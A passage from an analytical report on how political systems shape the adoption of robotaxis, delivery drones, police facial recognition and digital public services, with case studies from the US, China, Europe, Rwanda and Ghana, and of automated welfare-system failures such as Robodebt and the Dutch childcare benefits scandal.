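Driverless trucks have faced less opposition. In May a different House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill with a national framework for them, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026). Their title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, is an overstatement, since only the committee had passed the bill. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their trucks drive at least as safely as humans. It would also require a human on board school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials. A plausible reason for the wide margin is that federal law already overrides most state rules on interstate trucking safety, so the bill would take little power from the states, unlike the SELF DRIVE Act.

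The executive can act without Congress to some extent. In July 2026 the administration was drafting requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could raise the minimum standard in every state, but they would not stop a state from keeping robotaxis out.

### Britain, Germany and Abu Dhabi

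The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act ties safety to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, and a paid service also needs a national passenger permit.

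The Act also gives local licensing authorities a veto over taxi-like services, which in London means Transport for London. The UK government could have kept the whole decision for itself, whereas California, where power is much more divided, refused its cities a veto. A country's constitution therefore doesn't by itself determine how many consents a robotaxi needs. Ministers plan to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 and brought passenger permits for pilots forward to spring 2026. Baidu began road tests in London in July 2026 with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Freenow, and plans to carry the public in 2027, according to FintecDaily.

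Comparing Britain with the United States is a better way to isolate the effect of veto points, and Britain, which has fewer, was slower. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, more than three years before Britain had a law allowing them. The difference probably comes from existing law. Arizona allowed anything its laws did not forbid, so Waymo did not have to wait for a new one. British taxi law assumes a licensed driver, so Parliament had to change it.

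Germany's experience suggests that a clear national law is not enough to bring robotaxis quickly. Its law for Level 4 vehicles was in place by July 2021, earlier than in almost any other country. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the area after consulting the municipalities there, and operators who charge fares need a passenger transport licence. A human supervisor must be able to switch the car off remotely. In mid-2025, German robotaxi projects still had safety drivers on board. Few companies had a vehicle ready to submit, and European rules require approval before deployment, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The European Union also initially capped approvals for fully automated vehicles at 1,500 a year for each type.

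In Abu Dhabi, the emirate's transport regulator licenses self-driving services, and the federal government issues national licences. Public rides began on Yas Island in December 2021 with safety staff on board. The Chinese company WeRide received the first national licence in July 2023, and paid rides with nobody at the wheel began in November 2025. The government wanted the project and few people could have blocked it, but the move from supervised rides to driverless ones still took almost four years.

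### Speed within countries and between them

The time between a city's first public rides with a safety driver and its first paid rides without one depends on both how cautious officials are and how ready the technology is. Data on this interval are available for several cities.

| City and company | First public rides with a safety driver | Paid driverless rides | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
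| Wuhan, Baidu | May 2022 | August 2022 | 3 |
| San Francisco, Waymo | August 2021 | August 2023 | 24 |
| Beijing, Baidu | October 2020 | July 2023 | 33 |
| Phoenix area, Waymo | April 2017 | October 2020 | 42 |
| Abu Dhabi, WeRide | December 2021 | November 2025 | 47 |

Waymo skipped the first stage in Austin and opened to the public in March 2025 with no one in the driver's seat. The times therefore range from zero to 42 months in American cities and from 3 to 33 months in Chinese ones, so a city's country doesn't reliably predict how fast it moves.

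Phoenix was slow on this measure because Waymo was still developing the technology there, and Austin was quick because Waymo had finished most of that work elsewhere. By date, Phoenix was 34 months ahead of San Francisco, though some of that lead reflects its wide, sunny streets rather than Arizona's rules.

Wuhan and Beijing are easier to compare because Baidu was seeking permission from both in 2022. Wuhan granted it within months and eventually opened about 3,000 square kilometres to Baidu's cars. Beijing, where an accident would embarrass the national leadership, took almost a year longer to let Baidu charge for rides with no staff in the car. Differences between the two local governments probably explain much of that gap.

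Both countries have this internal variety, but for different reasons. China's ministries let cities experiment within limits, watch the results, and can extend a successful experiment or stop it. City leaders want the investment and the credit for a successful pilot, so they compete to host companies. Wuhan had no home company to favour, so it offered space to Baidu, a Beijing company.

American states compete for self-driving car companies, though no one organised this competition. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Arizona's governor publicly invited Uber to bring the cars there, and it did. A company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another, which puts pressure on the stricter state.

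However, competition between states may matter less than it seems. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each metropolitan area in September 2026.

| State | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Areas counted |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than 2,100 | San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| Arizona | More than 500 | Phoenix |
| Texas | More than 450 | Austin, Dallas, Houston; San Antonio has dozens more |
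| Florida | More than 250 | Miami, Orlando |
| Georgia | More than 200 | Atlanta |
| Tennessee | More than 100 | Nashville |

Waymo keeps roughly half its cars in California, the state with the longest approval chain. California has about 55 Waymo cars per million residents, compared with about 65 in Arizona and about 15 in Texas, whose rules were the lightest of the three for most of this period. California's dense, wealthy cities and its closeness to Waymo's headquarters seem to have mattered more than its longer approval process. Demand influenced where driverless service grew more than light rules did, though light rules helped determine where it started.

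### How many robotaxis are running

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles (AiSeek, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban*), which is probably close to the whole fleet. Waymo had service in 14 cities once Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Diego opened less than three weeks after the CPUC's approval, so Waymo was evidently waiting for it.

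Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reported in Sherwood News, doubling about every seven months. The company's latest public figure, given in November, was more than half a million. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles Waymo drove in the state carried no passenger, so distance driven overstates how much people use the service.

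Chinese operators are hard to rank because they publish different measures. Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026 put Apollo Go in 28 cities worldwide, with more than 240 million driverless kilometres, FintecDaily reported. Baidu counted 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, close to Waymo's 250,000 in April 2025. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025, and WeRide had nearly 750 at the end of October 2025. The Pony.ai and WeRide figures are a year old, and the permit freeze has since interrupted growth in China, so they are at best a rough guide to current fleets.

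### Drones: one national airspace

Local governments can open their roads to robotaxi companies, but national governments control airspace almost everywhere, because drones share it with helicopters and airliners that cross city and state borders. This removes much of the local competition that sped up robotaxi deployment in Wuhan and Phoenix. It also makes drone regulation about as centralised in the United States as in China.

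The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airspace, while states and cities mainly control the ground where drones take off and land. The FAA's 2016 rule for small drones requires the operator to keep the aircraft in sight. Delivery companies need to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so they have had to obtain an air carrier certificate, exemptions from rules written for aircraft with pilots on board, and permission for BVLOS flights. The FAA also reviews the environmental effects, and the public can comment. Wing, Google's sister company, became the first drone delivery company to receive an air carrier certificate in April 2019. The FAA issues all of these approvals, and together they have been slow enough to keep deliveries to a limited number of places.

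In 2012, Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace. The agency ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and then its successor, BEYOND, which ended in 2025. A second phase of BEYOND will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026). China handles robotaxis similarly, with a central authority choosing where experiments may happen.

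A general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approval with standard permits and certificates. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to make routine flights possible in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a 2024 law required the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024, but the agency did not do so until 7 August 2025, almost a year late. The law then gave it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to finish. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July and had still not released it on 3 December.

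Much of the difficulty is in deciding who gives way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The rule was late even though no state or city could have blocked it. A single agency can still be slow when it must consult everyone who flies and answer for any mid-air collision.

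China's leaders have promoted the "low-altitude economy", their term for delivery drones, air taxis and other commercial flight near the ground, and included it in the government's annual work report in March 2024. But the armed forces play a leading part in managing the country's airspace, so the ministries and cities that want more flights do not fully control where they can happen.

Under national rules in force since January 2024, operators can fly small drones below 120 metres outside controlled areas without applying each time, except for some flights, including those that drop goods. All other flights need approval. Operators must apply by noon the day before, and the air traffic authorities must answer by nine that evening. The procedure is fast and predictable, but only for operators who want to fly where the authorities are willing to approve flights.

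Drone rules also differ between Chinese cities. Shenzhen has courted the industry, and the delivery company Meituan has flown meals there by drone since 2021. Beijing makes it hard to fly drones, even though the national leadership has made the industry a priority. The entire city is controlled airspace, and city rules that took effect in May 2026 also restrict the sale and rental of drones.

The United States and China first approved drone delivery at nearly the same time. In October 2019, six months after the FAA certified Wing, China's aviation regulator licensed Antwork, a Hangzhou company, to deliver by drone in cities.

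### Rwanda and Ghana

Two much poorer countries were ahead of both. Rwanda began sending blood to hospitals by drone in October 2016, and Ghana opened a national drone service for blood, vaccines and medicines in April 2019. The American company Zipline runs both services, but it did not receive its own air carrier certificate from the FAA until June 2022.

Rwanda and Ghana differ clearly in regime type. Paul Kagame has been Rwanda's president since 2000 and wins elections with more than 90% of the vote, and the EIU classed the country as authoritarian when the drones arrived. In Ghana, power has passed peacefully between two main parties several times, and the EIU classed the country as a flawed democracy.

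Rwanda's government agreed terms with Zipline early in 2016, and flights started that autumn. In Ghana, the contract had to go through parliament. The opposition argued that the money would do more good in basic health care, and the country's medical association also raised doubts. Parliament approved the contract in December 2018 by 102 votes to 58, and the first centre opened four months later. The parliamentary process delayed Ghana by some months, but that explains only a small part of why it started two and a half years after Rwanda. Ghana also had the advantage that Zipline had already shown the system worked.

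The similarities between the two countries seem more important. Senior leaders in both wanted the project, and the health service was the customer, so the project didn't have to wait for a consumer market. One national aviation authority could grant the airspace, which was fairly empty, so collisions were a much smaller problem than they have been for the FAA, whose progress they have slowed. The benefit was easy to explain because hospitals on poor roads needed blood quickly. Nisingizwe and colleagues found in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022 that drones in Rwanda delivered blood, on average, more than an hour faster than road transport would have, and that after a year hospitals threw away about two-thirds less expired blood.

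Ghana's case shows that an elected government with an organised opposition can approve a national drone service within months once its leaders want one. Together, Rwanda and Ghana also suggest that a government buying a service for itself faces fewer obstacles than a company asking to sell one to the public. Two successes can't show that regime type is irrelevant, however. Rwanda and Ghana are well known because they adopted early, and many autocracies and democracies with equally bad roads did not.

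## Governments as buyers of surveillance and automated public services

When a state buys a technology for its own use, as Rwanda and Ghana did with blood deliveries, it needs little outside permission. Police who want facial recognition mainly need a supplier and money, so the pace of adoption depends mostly on the state's reasons for buying. A police force may want to catch thieves or identify protesters, a benefits agency usually wants to save money, and a ministry may simply want to look modern.

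Governments can adopt surveillance technology quickly even in pluralist countries. Clearview AI, an American company, matches faces against billions of photographs it copied from the internet. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at about 1,800 American public agencies had used or tested Clearview's system before March 2020, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. Few of these agencies legally needed anyone's consent. Courts, legislatures and the press could object only once they found out. Pluralism therefore probably affects whether a state keeps using such a system more than when it starts.

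### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and whether the purchases help the companies that sell it. They took data on unrest from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts these companies won. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured the companies' output using an official register of new software.

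Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. About 18 more incidents in a prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county, led to roughly 0.7 more police contracts for the technology in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. This corresponds to a 0.20 standard deviation increase in purchases for each standard deviation increase in unrest. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

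A growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force, in which case unrest would not be the cause of the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can stop or encourage a protest but should not directly affect a police software budget. They combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, with one another and with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day, because the weather matters little when nobody wants to protest. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure, to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the strongest was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Finally, they checked whether purchases also followed the part of unrest that the weather predicted.

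Purchases followed unrest predicted from the weather and unrest elsewhere, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This estimate may be too high, because the procedure splits the data at random and the median across 100 splits was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate. Storms could also affect police spending by damaging the local economy, but adjusting for local income and government revenue made no difference. The weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

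To see whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures with more and less of it responded to weather that favoured unrest. If W is how favourable the weather is and A is the police's existing stock of facial recognition contracts, both in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of W on unrest is

0.92 - 0.23 × A

Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation higher. A larger stock of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

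This result is weaker than the one on purchases. It is significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions of the analysis, and police who bought more facial recognition may also have suppressed protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested some alternative explanations and found that facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, and neither did a history of past unrest. Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, which suggests that the police were using the systems.

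The companies gained as well. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a firm registered about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Firms that won other kinds of government contract in places with similar unrest gained much less, which suggests that police work helped, perhaps by giving firms access to police data. After a police contract, a firm was also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only about 1% of the firms with such contracts exported at all, so the increase is large in relative terms but based on very few exporters.

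The number of registered products reveals little about their quality, and the algorithm that sorted them by customer was right only 72% of the time. The study also covers only one technology in one country. Facial recognition is unusually useful to police, unlike tractors or vaccines, which would not help suppress a protest. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not the main source of China's stability and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression. They could not check whether facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other fields.

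The study covers only China, so it also cannot separate the effect of autocracy from that of government purchasing in general. Elected governments can also create industries by buying from them. Beraja and colleagues point to technology that the American and Israeli militaries paid for and to France's state-led nuclear programme. The motive probably differs between regimes. The results fit Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that rulers readily adopt technology that protects their position, and autocrats have more to fear from street protest than governments that voters can replace.

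### Chinese surveillance systems abroad

The same group's study of AI exports found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examined what happened after the sale. It focused on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, because the research group AidData had recorded its deals with foreign governments. Those records cover 153 projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. Most of the money paid for telecommunications networks. Huawei also sells "Safe City" packages, which connect street cameras to police command centres.

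Democracies received about 55% of the total value, but Indonesia alone accounts for $391 million of it. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% went to autocracies. After Carter and Carter adjusted for other buyer traits, regime type made no difference to who bought. Larger and poorer countries bought more, as did countries that already received Chinese aid, as one would expect from a supplier with low prices and state-backed loans. This finding doesn't contradict the other study, since more governments want cheap phone networks than facial recognition.

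Countries that bought Huawei technology differ from those that did not, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Carter and Carter used generalised synthetic control, which estimates how digital repression changed over time in the countries that did not buy and fits that pattern to each buyer's record before its purchase. The method then projects what would have happened in the buyer's country without Huawei. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and what did happen.

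After the transfers, digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, internet filtering and the targeting of people for what they wrote online all increased in autocracies but not in democracies. General growth in a country's digital infrastructure had no such effect. Contracts are often secret, so some buyers were probably in the comparison group, which would make the estimates too low. The lack of an effect in democracies is less certain than the effect in autocracies, because a modest change could go undetected among a small number of buyers.

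Two of the buyers illustrate the difference Carter and Carter describe. In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni, and Huawei engineers helped them operate it, even though Uganda's constitution protects privacy. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei's transfers. In 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other parts of government. Prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. Huawei's technology did not cause the Costa Rican scandal, so the case illustrates what constrains a government that wants its citizens' data, regardless of who supplies the equipment.

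### Facial recognition under elected governments

Many democracies use surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The figures record whether a government uses such systems, not how much or against whom, and liberal democracies' greater wealth may partly explain their higher share. Still, the figures cast doubt on the idea that elected governments refrain from using AI surveillance. Lucaccini (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, also found that elected governments adopt digital repression practices under certain conditions.

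American cities are the clearest examples of a pluralist system stopping the state's own purchases. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed within 16 months. Local campaigners could win because American cities control their own police, so they needed to persuade only a majority of the city council.

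Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, amid a sharp rise in murders, its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crime. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it without specific authorisation in 2021 and allowed it for a list of purposes a year later. In a system with many decision-makers, a body that has the power to both impose and lift a restriction can lift it about as easily as it imposed it.

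Enforcement was another weakness. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also had a ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for about two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for specific suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. The council had not known about them, so it had little chance to use its power to object until journalists found out.

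The European Union has gone further than the United States by writing limits into law for all its members. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law to use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act sets much looser limits on searching recorded footage, which police do far more often, and it does not cover national security.

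In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, a minor offence. The Budapest march went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not fine those who took part. V-Dem classes Hungary in that period as an electoral autocracy, but it was also bound by EU law. It is hard to tell whether EU law, the size of the crowd or fear of bad publicity restrained the police.

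Britain has no law specific to facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, and chief constables decide whether to use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force changed its policies and resumed using it. London's Metropolitan Police reported 203 deployments and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces, or about 3,200 for each arrest. The Met counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people.

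In January 2026 the UK government announced an increase in the number of vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50, while it was still consulting on whether the technology needed its own law. Britain has few veto points between elections, and existing law did not prevent deployment, unlike with robotaxis. Its police have therefore become some of the heaviest users of live facial recognition in any democracy. British councils cannot ban their police from using the technology, as city councils in California can.

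### Digital public services

Most of what governments buy is less contentious than surveillance, such as systems for filing taxes, renewing licences and claiming benefits. The United Nations has ranked its members on digital government since the early 2000s. Its E-Government Development Index is the average of three scores, each from 0 to 1, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure, and human capital, which mostly reflects education. Only a third of the index measures what governments offer online, so a country can rise in the ranking by connecting more households to broadband.

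South Korea ranked first in the 2026 E-Government Development Index, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The top ten also included Saudi Arabia, Iceland, Britain, Finland and Australia. The table gives the rankings of five governments with very different regimes, using figures from Xinhua, Emirates 24|7's *UAE rises to fifth globally in E-Government Development Index* (2026) and the United Nations' *2024 E-Government Development Index*.

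| Country | How rulers come to power | UN rank, 2024 | UN rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Competitive elections | 1 | 2 |
| Estonia | Competitive elections | 2 | 8 |
| Singapore | Elections that one party always wins | 3 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | Hereditary rulers | 11 | 5 |
| China | One party, no competitive national elections | 35 | Outside the top ten |

Estonia's fall probably means little, because the leaders' scores are close. In 2024 Denmark, in first place, scored only 0.0245 more than Saudi Arabia, in sixth. China scored 0.8743 in 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, far above the world average of 0.6675 and slightly above its own 0.8718 in 2024. The survey also rates the largest city in each country, and Shanghai did better than China as a whole, sharing twelfth place with London, Tokyo and Moscow. Of the six cities that tied for first, Dubai, Riyadh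 and Manama are in Gulf monarchies, and Madrid, São Paulo and Vienna are in democracies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, scores policies on matters such as data sharing and designing services around users in its own Digital Government Index. South Korea, Australia and Portugal led the 2025 edition, with Estonia sixth and Denmark eighth, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). The average score of the 42 countries rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70. Denmark's rose by only 0.02, to 0.83, according to the OECD, so the others are catching up. The index cannot be used to compare regimes, because it leaves out Singapore, the UAE and China, which are not OECD members.

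Apart from China, all five leading countries in the table are small and fairly rich, and each gave its residents a single digital identity that works across many services, regardless of regime type. Some democratic and some authoritarian governments have also made digital services compulsory. Denmark's elected parliament, for example, made digital mail from the authorities compulsory for adults from 2014, with exemptions for people who cannot use it.

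Statistical studies disagree about whether democracies are ahead in e-government. *Political determinants of e-government performance revisited* (Stier, 2015) applied the same analysis to all seven editions of the UN index then available. Democracy was at first the main political factor behind high scores, which Stier attributed to an environment that favours innovation. Autocracies then caught up, partly to encourage support for the regime online and partly to gain legitimacy through better economic performance. Government capacity became more important as the systems became more complex.

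Stier's conference paper *Political Determinants of E-Government Development* found no advantage for democracies when countries were divided into democracies and autocracies by a threshold instead of placed on a graded scale. Stier also points out a basic mistake in other studies, which match the UN's e-government index with political data from the year the index was published. The UN's assessors examine government websites the year before each edition comes out, so these studies try to explain e-government development with political data from a later year.

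Bougherra, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *E-government performance in democracies versus autocracies*, concluded from correlations and expert interviews that democracies do better. The correlations don't rule out wealth as the explanation, so Stier's regressions are stronger evidence. Both studies acknowledge that the UN index measures what governments provide, not whether it helps anyone. Stier suggested that some autocracies' high scores could be window-dressing.

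An autocrat may also value a service that works well, because it wins support. Sinanoglu and von Schiller (2026), in *Reality Check on Donor Expectations*, counted 88 authoritarian regimes with digital government projects. Foreign donors often fund such projects in the hope of strengthening democracy, yet electoral autocracies receive 48.6% of the aid for them. Sinanoglu and von Schiller also ran an experiment on CIMER, a Turkish petition platform that received 5.5 million petitions in 2025, according to the government. They showed Turkish voters messages that presented CIMER as effective. The messages raised trust in state institutions, even among voters who opposed the government. Opponents who saw them also gave more to state institutions when asked to divide an imaginary $1,000.

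The messages did not make President Erdoğan more popular. The experiment also tested propaganda about the platform, not the platform itself, and people may be more generous with hypothetical money than with their own. Still, the experiment suggests why an autocracy might build good public services quickly without pressure from elections.

### When automated systems harmed people

The rankings don't measure what happens when a system treats people wrongly. Five well-documented cases, from two pluralist democracies and two centralised states, differ greatly in how long the harm lasted.

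| Case | Start | Public knowledge | Correction | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2016 | December 2016 | November 2019 | Legal aid lawyers, in court |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2014 | 2017 | October 2019 onwards | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and two MPs |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | 2014 | February 2020 | Campaign groups and a trade union, in court |
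| TraceTogether data, Singapore | March 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 | A question in parliament and public anger |
| Health codes, Henan, China | June 2022 | Within days | June 2022 | Bank depositors and the press, then party investigators |

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency used to recover overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight of the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for six months with no earnings, the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so as having hidden income while on benefits. The recipient then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. Automation removed most of the staff checks, and the number of letters sent to recipients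 rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government had reason to know that this was unlawful. A department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow averaging. Recipients complained publicly within months, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that such debts had no legal basis, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor stopped. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the government cancelled her debt, which ended the case before a judgment. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared that the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, was invalid. It later promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission set up by a new government in 2022 found that officials had misled the ombudsman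 who investigated in 2017.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the whole allowance back, leaving some owing tens of thousands of euros. A risk model that helped choose whom to check treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging decisions for parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL investigated from 2018, and the MPs Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt kept asking for documents.

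Courts ended Robodebt, but in the Netherlands they made matters worse for years. Parliament had passed the strict law, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted until October 2019 that it required full repayment. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". Even in a country with many bodies able to object, a harmful policy can continue if most of them agree with it.

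Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from several public bodies, including tax, benefit and housing records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Parliament approved its legal basis with little debate, and the authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret. A group of civil rights organisations and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life because nobody outside could check how the system reached its results. The government did not appeal. Unlike in the other cases, the plaintiffs did not have to show that the system had wrongly accused anyone.

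Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020, and a minister said that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, answering a question from a ruling-party MP, the government admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law within a month that limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, which still allowed some of what the government had promised not to do.

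In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, the health codes on their phones turned red, marking them as Covid risks and barring them from trains and public buildings. Some depositors who had stayed home also got red codes after scanning a Zhengzhou code that others had sent them. Depositors shared their experiences online, Chinese newspapers reported the story, and well-known commentators condemned it. Within about ten days, the city's party disciplinary body announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and punished five officials.

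China corrected its case in days, while Australia took more than three years and the Netherlands more than five. Part of the reason is that the harm in Henan was easy to see, because over a thousand people who were already in touch with one another got the same false result at the same time. In Australia, a Robodebt letter looked to each recipient like a mistake about their own income, and many assumed they were at fault.

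The governments' motives also differed. Robodebt was meant to save billions, so ministers had reasons to defend it. The officials in Zhengzhou had misused a system that Beijing needed people to trust during the pandemic, and punishing five of them did the national leadership no harm. If the leadership had wanted the depositors stopped, no court or opposition party could have overruled it. In July, a crowd of men broke up another protest by depositors in Zhengzhou while police looked on, although the authorities began repaying smaller deposits that month.

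The correction in Henan was also narrower. The Australian and Dutch cases ended the practices, while in China the health codes stayed in use until the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy that December. No court considered whether officials could use the codes to control people's movements. Seven months before the Henan case, the human rights lawyer Xie Yang reported that his code turned red as he was about to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of a jailed journalist. The authorities announced no investigation.

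## Who can object, and what objection changes

The Henan depositors had no independent court to turn to, so they complained online and to journalists. Robodebt ended because Australian claimants could sue. People who object to a robotaxi or a data centre also depend on the ways to object that their country offers.

| Channel | Where people can use it | The most it can usually achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
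| Courts | Countries where judges can overrule the government | Refusal, if the law favours the objectors | San Francisco's suit over robotaxis, which failed |
| Councils and legislatures | Places where an elected body has power over the technology | Refusal or conditions | Washington, D.C.'s stalled robotaxi bill |
| Ballot measures | Some American states and towns, Switzerland and a few other places | Refusal | Votes on data centres in November 2026 |
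| Independent unions | Most democracies | Delay or conditions, usually through a court or legislature | The campaign against driverless trucks |
| Press | Most democracies, and China within limits | Publicity, which may move officials | The Dutch childcare benefits scandal |
| Street protest | Legal in democracies, dangerous in many autocracies | A suspension, sometimes a change of policy | Los Angeles in June 2025 |
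| Online complaints and petitions | Almost everywhere | Delay or conditions, if officials choose to respond | Wuhan in 2024 |

Britain, a centralised democracy, has most of these channels, but a government with a majority in Parliament can pass a law to reverse a court defeat. The UAE bans strikes and has no legal trade unions, so residents mostly rely on complaints to officials. Even in the United States, which has every channel in the table, objectors often fail because the body they can influence doesn't make the decision.

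### San Francisco against the state

San Francisco opposed driverless taxis for years but barely slowed them. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had refused to give cities a veto, so San Francisco could only try to persuade the commission.

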